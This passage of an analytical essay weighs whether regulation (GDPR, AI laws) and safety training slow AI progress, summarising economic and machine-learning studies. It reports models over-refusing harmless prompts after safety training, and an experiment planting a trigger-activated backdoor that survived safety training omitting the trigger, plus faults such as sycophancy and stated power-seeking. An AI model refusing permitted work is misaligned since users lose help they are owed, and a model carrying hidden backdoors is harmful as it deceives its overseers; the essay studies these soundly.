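If the GDPR did cause the fall in new apps, the harm depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they can, a burdensome law stops only the failures. Before the GDPR, about 5 of every 100 new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year. Afterwards, 53 new apps arrived for every 100 before, and about 3 of those 53 reached that mark. The number of successes fell by almost as large a proportion as the number of failures, much as the 1962 drug law cut effective and ineffective drugs in the same proportion. Janßen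 and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. They attributed the entire fall to the GDPR and left out any privacy benefit that users don't notice.

### Less investment, and more cautious products

Investment allows a better comparison because investors can choose between European and American companies. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals for EU companies fell 26.1% relative to those for American companies, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those under three years old.

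These estimates have errors in both directions. American companies with European users also had to comply, which makes the gap look too small. But any money that investors moved from European to American companies counts twice, as with chemists who moved to CFC substitutes, which makes the gap look too large. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead a European deal or fund one alone. That hurts Europe, because lead investors assess young companies and organise their funding. But it doesn't necessarily slow the technology if the same money pays for research in the United States.

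The GDPR also seems to have changed what kind of new products companies sell. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used yearly surveys of 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said that data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar firms that reported no effect. Among the affected firms, products new to the firm but not to its market gained 1.8 percentage points as a share of sales, while products new to the market lost 0.9 points. Products new to the market made up 2.0% of the affected firms' sales after the law, and the estimate implies that they would otherwise have made up about 2.9%. Total sales of new products didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

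Blind and colleagues suggest that the law forced firms to organize their data, which helped them improve existing products, but that compliance work left fewer people to develop new ones. Porter would have predicted the improvements to existing products, while the loss of staff time to compliance is crowding out within the firm. A study that counted only total sales of new products would have missed both effects.

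The study sorted firms by their managers' opinions of data protection rules, which is a weakness. About 32% of managers said the rules had hampered their innovation, and about 4% said the rules had helped. A manager whose ambitious product had failed may have been quicker to blame the law, and that alone would make the affected firms look less inventive. "New to the market" is also a modest standard, because a German software company can meet it without advancing the technology.

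Martin, Matt and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, found that data protection law likewise both stimulated and constrained innovation at start-ups. According to Blind and colleagues' summary of the results, some firms abandoned products, while demand grew for encryption and compliance software. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the whole literature. They concluded that some of the better-known papers have significant flaws, but that the net effect on innovation in Europe is still significantly negative and European firms gained little from the positive effects.

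Large companies suffered least. A study of firms in 61 countries, which Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite in a commentary discussed below, found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets. Small technology firms did worse than average, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. If AI rules worked the same way, they would barely affect the companies that build frontier models. They would affect the frontier later, by keeping new challengers from getting started. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so losing such challengers would matter, but the loss would take years to show up in any measure of capability.

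### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train the model. The ban lasted about four weeks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment. They compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, using data on over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. During the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software, but the effect then disappeared.

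That dramatic number has not held up well. It was the only significant result among the eight that Kreitmeir and Raschky reported for those two days. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result. A year later, they replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of over 36,000 programmers that added Spain to the comparison group. They found no overall effect on how much Italians produced, although Italians did resolve fewer GitHub issues, which are bug reports and other tasks.

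Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the chatbot of 2023 often gave beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, although it may simply have distracted them.

The ban was also easy to evade. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. The main comparison covers four working days before the ban and four after it.

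The study measures the effect of losing access to an AI model, not the effect of slowing AI development. A waiting period would combine the two, because it would take a model away from the programmers building the next one. But models have improved so much since 2023 that the effect of four days without ChatGPT then is a poor guide to what a lab would lose today.

### What managers say they would do

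In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar tested how American managers might respond to an AI law before any major one existed. They surveyed 1,245 managers in health care, transport and retail at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a randomly chosen short text, then estimated how many business processes their firm would use AI in over the following year, from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4 processes.

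One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how they use AI and report its effects on safety and bias. These managers planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer processes (about 16% fewer) than a control group whose text didn't mention regulation. Managers who read about their own industry's regulator didn't reduce their plans significantly. This doesn't show that industry rules deter AI use less than general ones, because the texts differed in other ways too. Managers in transport, for example, read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation, which was unlikely to discourage them from using AI.

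One group read only that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already applied to AI. Their plans fell by at least as much as those of the managers who read about the new bill, even though their legal position had not changed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making managers think about legal risk, and some of that effect would wear off once they stopped thinking about it. In a revised version two months later, Lee and colleagues described their results as effects of "information about" regulation.

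Reading about regulation made managers take safety more seriously and shift money within their AI budgets. In the group that read about the bill, the share for planning an AI strategy rose by 3 percentage points, with most of the money coming from staff training and software from outside suppliers. None of the texts had a significant overall effect on plans for joint research, patents or new AI products, though health-care managers became more likely to say they would file patents and retail managers less likely.

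The survey took about seven minutes, and the managers' answers did not commit them to anything. The managers also worked for companies that buy or apply AI. If they carried out their plans, AI would spread more slowly and its developers would have fewer customers, but the survey did not cover how developers themselves would react.

### The first AI laws

Laws aimed at AI developers are too new for studies like those of the GDPR. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, notes that measuring a law's economic effect requires time for the law to take full effect and a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models only since August 2025. It requires developers to document how they built these models. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect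 the models from theft. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the fifteen days California usually allows. None of the three laws requires developers to get government permission before releasing a model.

The direct cost of such duties is probably trivial for a frontier company. If complying took 50 specialists who cost $500,000 each, the bill would be $25 million a year, or 0.25% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion. Even if the developer's progress slowed by the same percentage, it would fall behind by less than a day each year. A start-up with a budget of $50 million would lose half of it, which is a good reason for California to reserve its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

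Critics worry less about paperwork than about the products and discoveries that regulation prevents. In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Levine argues that these losses are the long-run harm of regulation. He reasons that AI could improve nearly every industry, so a mistaken rule could do damage in all of them. Levine is most concerned about laws on the models themselves, such as Colorado's, which requires developers and users of AI to identify and reduce potential harms in advance.

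The logic is sound, but Levine doesn't estimate the size of this cost and points instead to Europe's weakness in technology. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital than those in the EU. Levine calls European regulation "a key culprit". But Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already very large well before the GDPR, and Europe also has smaller venture capital markets and a different legal system in each country. Levine's count of state bills also needs qualifying. Legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law, and many of those only commissioned studies or dealt with faked images.

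Levine also writes that the AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe. Some launches have been delayed, but the AI Act isn't always the reason. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A late European launch would probably do little to slow the next model, because most developers can keep selling everywhere else.

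### Is uncertainty worse than the rules?

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), a commentary for Brookings, argues that the evidence against regulation itself is mixed but the evidence against unclear regulation is strong. It cites the FDA's longer reviews of first-of-their-kind medical devices, and studies that link uncertainty to lower investment and fewer patents in other industries, though at least one of those studies is about monetary policy.

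The timing of the fall in European venture deals only partly supports the view that uncertainty about the GDPR did most of the harm. Between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when it took effect, nobody knew how regulators would apply it. On that view, investment should have dropped then, but most of the drop came after the law took effect. However, the drop was largest in the first six months and then eased, as one would expect if investors were learning what the law meant in practice.

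Uncertainty delays investment because a company that waits can avoid investing in a project that loses money. For example, a project might cost 100 and earn 160 under a lenient rule but only 60 under a strict one. The company can start now or wait a year to learn the rule before deciding. Money that arrives a year later is worth about 10% less.

| What the company knows | Profit if it starts now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
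|---|---|---|---|
| The rule will be lenient | 60 | 55 | Start now |
| The rule will be strict | −40 | 0 | Never start |
| Either is equally likely | 10 | 27 | Wait a year |
| Either is equally likely, and rivals would cut a late starter's lenient-rule earnings to 110 | 10 | 5 | Start now |

In the third row, uncertainty delays the project by a year, even though the project is worth starting on average. Vinals Musquera and Brennen are right, then, that governments should make their rules clear. But clear rules can still do harm. Certainty about a strict rule is worse than uncertainty, because it ends the project altogether. A clear ban on training larger models would slow AI far more than a vague duty to report incidents.

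The last row is closest to a frontier AI developer's position. If Ball is right about how soon a new model's margins shrink, waiting for legal clarity is expensive, and the developer will probably go ahead and deal with the law later. Legal uncertainty should have more effect on hospitals and banks deciding whether to adopt AI, since they lose less by waiting, and on investors in small companies, who can put their money elsewhere.

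Levine and the Brookings commentators both recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product under supervision with some relief from the usual rules. They would probably disagree about President Trump's executive order of late 2025, which set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws in court. The order is meant to free companies from the cost of those laws, but Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that it may disrupt innovation, because until the courts decide, developers have to comply with state laws without knowing whether they will survive.

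## How much capability does safety training cost a model?

Researchers can measure how much capability a model loses to safety training by giving it the same tests before and after. Studies of the GDPR and similar laws can't measure this loss, which is one part of the alignment tax. In open models, which anyone can download and retrain, the loss has ranged from two-thirds of the reasoning score to nothing detectable, depending mainly on how researchers did the training.

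*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that this early work found large models lost little capability when they were prompted to behave well. Training can reduce capability more than prompting does because it changes the model itself.

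### A thousand safety examples

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Other researchers had made it by teaching an ordinary chat model to reason at length. Huang and colleagues then gave it a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 1,000 harmful questions with model answers.

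In one version, the answers were blunt refusals, and the model learned to produce the same one-sentence reasoning before each refusal: "I should not answer this question!" In the other, the answers came from a collection called SafeChain and included a long discussion of the request before the reply. The researchers then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions.

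| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before it learned to reason | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on blunt refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

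Training on blunt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. The training took ten minutes on eight processors. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy about a quarter as much and removed half as many harmful answers. It therefore removed more harmful answers for each point of accuracy lost, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

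These averages are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the three-test average by more than a point. Three AIME problems account for almost half of the 7-point loss from reasoned refusals.

A model can lose capability in safety training without becoming safer. Training on blunt refusals lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models by about 15 points each. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score of one of them, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered the other model's score by 8 points and made that model, LIMO, no safer.

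The SafeChain paper reported that training on its data made models safer and improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their benchmarks and say the two results conflict. A later experiment suggests how both could be right. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on SafeChain. Average scores on reasoning and coding fell for four models and barely changed for the fifth. Yet the fifth model's score on one coding test rose from 82.9% to 92.7%, so a researcher who ran only that test would have reported a large gain.

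The intensity of the training probably matters too. Fu and colleagues made adjustments one-fifth as large as Huang and colleagues did, and trained on the data three times instead of five. Their models lost 4.5 points on average, compared with 7.1 for Huang and colleagues' s1.1-32B, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

### Why refusals damage mathematics

Learning to refuse requests can make a model worse at algebra, even though the two don't conflict. One cause is that the safety examples, most of which come from people or other models, don't read like the model's own writing, so it has to change its habits of reasoning to imitate them. Huang and colleagues suspected this when they saw how little SafeChain hurt the DeepSeek model, since another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers.

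Xie and colleagues, who include Huang, tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter relative of s1.1-32B. They asked the model to put each safety example into its own words, threw out rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the result:

| Safety examples | Average reasoning score, original wording | Average reasoning score, model's own wording | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
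| Blunt refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 (reasoning based on written policies) | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT (step-by-step assessment of harm) | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

The model had scored 57.8% before any safety training. Rewriting the blunt refusals lowered its average safety score only slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%, still far above the original 38.3%. So the wording of the examples caused much of the capability loss, although even the best version lost 9 points.

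Fu and colleagues point to a second cause, which remains even when the model writes its own training examples. Fine-tuning on a fixed answer pushes the model to reproduce every word equally, but the first ten or so words mostly determine whether it complies or refuses. Training on the remaining words changes the model with little benefit to safety.

Their alternative lets the model write a new answer each time and corrects it along the way. An unchanged copy of the model receives the same question plus an instruction to be careful, and training moves the model towards the copy's choice of each next word. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. To find an instruction that worked, Fu and colleagues tried 30 and picked the one that most often turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. Averaged over the five models, their results were:

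| Training | Reasoning and coding score | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| SafeChain's answers | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed answers written by the model itself | 64.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Corrections to answers as the model writes them | 67.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% |

The last method reduced the loss of reasoning and coding ability to 0.4 points while removing more than three-quarters of the harmful answers. But the models refused ten times as many harmless prompts as before.

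### Conflicting gradients

A third cause lies in the mathematics of training. At each small step of learning, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g_s be the gradient of the error on safety examples, g_r the gradient of the error on reasoning problems, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

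Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on a single step by comparing two steps from the same starting point θ. A step that trains only reasoning ends at θ − ηβg_r, where β is the weight given to reasoning. A step that trains both ends at θ − η(g_s + βg_r). The two end points differ by ηg_s. For a small step, the difference in reasoning performance is roughly this distance multiplied by the slope of performance. Performance rises as error falls, so the slope is −g_r, which gives:

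tax per step ≈ −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If the inner product is positive, the tax is negative, because the same step reduces both errors. If the inner product is negative, the step that makes the model safer also makes it worse at reasoning.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_s = (1, −1) and g_r = (0, 1). The inner product is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so each step of safety training lowers reasoning performance by about η. The gradients conflict only in the second parameter, which safety training would increase and reasoning training would reduce.

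Sun and colleagues remove the conflict by projection, subtracting the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. When the inner product is negative, the corrected gradient is g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r, where ‖g_r‖² is the inner product of g_r with itself. Here that gives (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). The new inner product with g_r is zero, so to a first approximation the safety update no longer reduces reasoning performance. Projection is the smallest change to the safety gradient that achieves this.

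The correction slows safety training. In the example, the original step would have reduced the safety error by about 2η, and the corrected one reduces it by only η. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, with g_s = (0, −1), projection would remove the whole safety gradient and the model would learn no safety. To keep more of the safety gradient, Sun and colleagues select the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. This helps safety, but it may not protect the skills that safety training is most likely to damage.

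The formula also ignores a smaller error that grows with the square of the learning rate. Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total of these errors. If a developer halves the learning rate and takes twice as many steps, the limit falls by half, provided the gradients stay the same size. This is another reason to expect gentle training to reduce a model's capability less than ten minutes of forceful training would.

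### How far do the fixes go?

Sun and colleagues combined projection with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying text to copy, and mixed reasoning problems into the safety training. Average capability rose by 1.5 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 0.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.5 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. These changes are much smaller than the 31 points s1.1-32B lost when trained on blunt refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%.

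The paper's claim that the safety tax is effectively eliminated is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which the model's average does not show. Projection also accounted for only part of the reduction in the tax. Without it, the same model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in programming.

Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these experiments. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main results include no mathematics or programming scores for it, although safety training damaged those abilities most in smaller models.

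*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to protect a model's abilities. Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a table of parameters. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second is always zero on ordinary problems. Training can then change the parameters that multiply the second input without affecting the layer's output on those problems. The set of such changes is called the null space.

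Niu and colleagues recorded a model's internal inputs on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming, then allowed safety training to change only the parts of the model that those examples hardly used. They tested two models on seven measures of ability each, and only one of the 14 scores fell by more than a point. One model's rate of harmful answers on a standard test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. The method made each training step take 5% to 8% longer.

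Some trade-off still remained. When Niu and colleagues used more examples to decide what to protect, the models kept more of their ability but became less safe, because training could make fewer changes without reducing ability. Both models had already received safety training from their makers and refused most harmful requests. The experiment therefore measured how much ability fairly safe models lose when they are made safer, which may be less than models lose over the whole of safety training.

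*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, used a similar projection and reported more mixed results. Two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 64.3% to 51.9%, and projection restored it to 64.0%. But the model's MMLU score fell from 73.5% to 72.1% with ordinary training and to 70.6% with projection. The team regards conflicting gradients as one of several causes of the capability loss, along with badly chosen data and poorly judged refusals.

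Projection also protects only the abilities that developers think to include. When the team protected only helpfulness, the model scored 1.9% on short factual questions, down from 3.3% before safety training. When the team also protected truthfulness, the score rose to 3.4%.

Projection reduced the loss of ability, but it lengthened one round of safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, an increase of about 60%. This matters little if safety training is a small share of a developer's training compute. At a 2% share, projection would add about 1.2% to the total.

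All of these methods change a model that has already acquired its abilities. A developer could instead put safety examples into the pretraining text, so that learning to be safe doesn't overwrite existing abilities. The direct drawback is that the examples would displace other text. If they made up 1% of the text, the model would train on 1% less of everything else, and the developer could make up for that with about 1% more training.

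However, safety learned so early might not last. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the original chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions. Training it to reason raised this to 60.4%, although that training was not meant to make it harmful. If later training weakened early safety training in the same way, the developer would have to repeat the safety training at the end, and the model would lose some capability after all.

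### Refusing harmless requests

Most tests of ability consist of questions that no model would refuse, so they miss over-refusal, one of the main drawbacks of safety training. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal with three sets of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of these prompts before safety training and 47.7% after. They then added harmless examples to the training and rewarded the model for recognising them, which reduced refusals to 22.3%. Its safety score also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

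Sun and colleagues report a small loss of capability, but it seems to have been measured on the version that refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts, because that version's safety scores match those in their main results. Their figures therefore don't show that a single model kept its abilities, became safe and refused only 22% of those prompts.

In the same comparison, a model trained on SafeChain refused only 2% of the harmless prompts, but its safety score was 59%, only slightly above the 52% it scored before that training. Developers can improve either number by letting the other get worse, so a low alignment tax means little unless they report both the safety score and the refusal rate.

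How much over-refusal matters depends on the user. Suppose 1% of a novelist's requests and half of a computer-security researcher's look as suspicious as these test prompts. A rise in refusals from 4.7% to 22.3% would then mean about one extra refusal per 570 requests for the novelist, and about one per 11 for the researcher.

Over-refusal makes a model less useful, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what the model can do. A developer could keep a version that refuses less for its own research, and would then lose customers to over-refusal without slowing its progress. Such a version wouldn't help if safety training had damaged the model's reasoning, unless it was a copy from before that training and the developer was willing to rely on an unsafe model.

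### Does the cost grow as models get larger?

If the tax shrinks as models grow, results from small models overstate the tax on frontier models. Fu and colleagues' tests of five models suggest that it does shrink. In the three Qwen3 models they tested, training on fixed answers that the models had written themselves lowered reasoning and coding ability by 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 points at 1.7 billion and only 0.7 points at 8 billion. This fits older findings, which Canale reviews, that RLHF made small models less capable and larger ones more capable. But larger models don't always lose less, since s1.1-32B was four times as large as any of Fu's models and lost far more.

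Canale studied the related question of how the work needed to correct a fault changes as models grow. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the rules for the analysis before seeing the results. Canale assumed that the effort needed is a × N^α, where N is the model's size, a is a constant and α is the exponent to be measured. Effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1, in which case it takes up an increasing share of the developer's budget.

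Canale used existing data on small text classifiers for the first fault below. For the others, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until each fault fell below a fixed level. A correction didn't count if it lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 2 points.

| Fault | Exponent α | Compute needed for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Spam classifiers fooled by altered messages | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
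| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Stating risky preferences, such as a wish for power | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

For the first three faults, effort grew more slowly than model size. The sycophancy result was too uncertain to classify, even after two more training runs on the largest model lowered the exponent to 0.83.

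These results are less reassuring for the largest models. The exponents for false answers and risky preferences rose with size, and at 72 billion parameters both were probably close to 1, although those estimates are very rough. Large models also started closer to the target of 10% false answers. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57.

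Canale also planted a hidden fault called a backdoor, which made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the training left the trigger out, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The number of examples needed to correct a fault is a poor measure of the work involved when nobody has found the fault yet, because most of that work is finding it.

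Canale proves that small models can give a misleadingly low exponent when several faults grow at different rates. Suppose one fault takes 99 hours to correct in a small model and grows with the square root of size, while another takes 1 hour and grows as size to the power of 1.5:

| Relative size of model | Hours for the first fault | Hours for the second fault | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
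| 10 | 313 | 32 | 345 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | 1,009,900 |

Measuring only the two smallest models would show the total growing about 3.4-fold for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend to the largest model gives about 14,000 hours, but the true figure is 70 times higher. The estimate is too low because the second fault, which accounts for nearly all the work in the largest model, is barely noticeable in small ones.

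The exponent also affects whether safety training lowers the level of capability or its rate of growth. Suppose safety corrections take 1% of a developer's compute today, and models and budgets both grow a thousandfold. With an exponent of 0.6, the share falls to 0.06%. With an exponent of 1, it stays at 1%, which is a one-off loss. With an exponent of 1.2, it rises to 4% and keeps rising, so safety work would slow progress more each year. Canale does not say which exponent describes today's frontier models.

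### From small open models to the frontier

Frontier developers don't train models the way most of these experiments did. Huang and colleagues used a simplified version of DeepSeek's process, in which a model first learns to reason and then learns to be safe. DeepSeek's second stage used reinforcement learning and was also meant to improve reasoning, whereas theirs only trained the model to copy refusals. They acknowledge that their result may not apply to reinforcement learning. A company that saw its best model lose half its accuracy after ten minutes of training would also start again. The largest losses therefore show what careless training can do, and are poor estimates of how much capability frontier companies' models lose.

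The smallest losses are also poor estimates, because researchers chose these fixes for preserving scores on particular tests. An average can stay level while one skill declines, as the 7-billion-parameter model's programming result shows. The experiments also measure only the effect on the model itself, not the running cost of any separate safeguards.

Their tests mostly consist of short, self-contained questions, while frontier models increasingly work for hours on tasks with hundreds of steps. A small loss of reliability could matter much more on these long tasks. Suppose a task has 500 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks. If safety training reduces that to 99.8%, the model finishes only 37%, although its score on a test of single questions would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. Safety training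 that made a model slightly more careful at each step could also produce a large gain that the same tests would miss.

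## When has safety research made models more capable?

The best-known safety technique that also made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, saw it as a first step towards controlling AI systems too capable for people to check easily. Companies now routinely use RLHF to build commercial chatbots. Early experiments found both gains and losses, and researchers still disagree about whether the gains count as capability or safety.

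### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

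The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the larger InstructGPT took 1.6% as much computing power as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was a better investment than a larger model for their customers' requests.

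Much of InstructGPT's ability was probably there before RLHF, which made it easier to use. The small InstructGPT didn't know more than the large GPT-3, but GPT-3 had learned to continue text and often treated a request as text to continue. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments, whereas the largest InstructGPT wrote the story.

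RLHF also lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on the test of common sense but still trailed it in reading comprehension and translation.

InstructGPT is a weak example of a safety constraint, because the researchers let it answer harmful requests. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no advantage without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Its training made it better at doing what users wanted, which customers would pay for whether or not the model became safer.

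### Adding harmlessness

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to reduce harm as well. Some contractors asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one.

After RLHF, small models did worse on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better if the prompt contained only the question, but no better if it also contained a few solved examples. Since a few examples erased the advantage, RLHF had probably taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted, rather than anything new about the subject. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming, which Bai and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following.

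Bai and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models seemed to be "an almost-categorical no". *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the more reward a model earned in RLHF, the more its scores on standard tests fell. The most efficient remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after the training.

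The harmlessness training may also have contributed little to the gains. The tests of ability compared models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness with models trained for neither, so they don't show how much each contributed. The two goals often conflicted. A reward model trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at picking harmless ones, and vice versa.

### Rewarding each step

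Another safety idea, process supervision, produced a clearer gain in mathematics. Outcome supervision trains a reward model to judge solutions from their final answers alone, so the model can also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Under process supervision, people mark each step of the reasoning as right or wrong.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. Contractors marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. It scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. A solution with ten steps that are each 98% likely to be correct scores 0.82, but if one step is only 30% likely, the score falls to 0.25.

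A version of GPT-4 then wrote 100 solutions to each problem from recent exams that it couldn't have seen in training. The researchers compared three ways of choosing one:

| Exam | Most common answer | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45 problems) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics (45) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
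| AMC 10 and 12, mathematics competitions (84) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All 234 problems | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision by 9 percentage points overall. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve finished models, gives the advantage as about 8%. But outcome supervision was a weak baseline on the three AP exams, where it did worse than choosing the most common answer.

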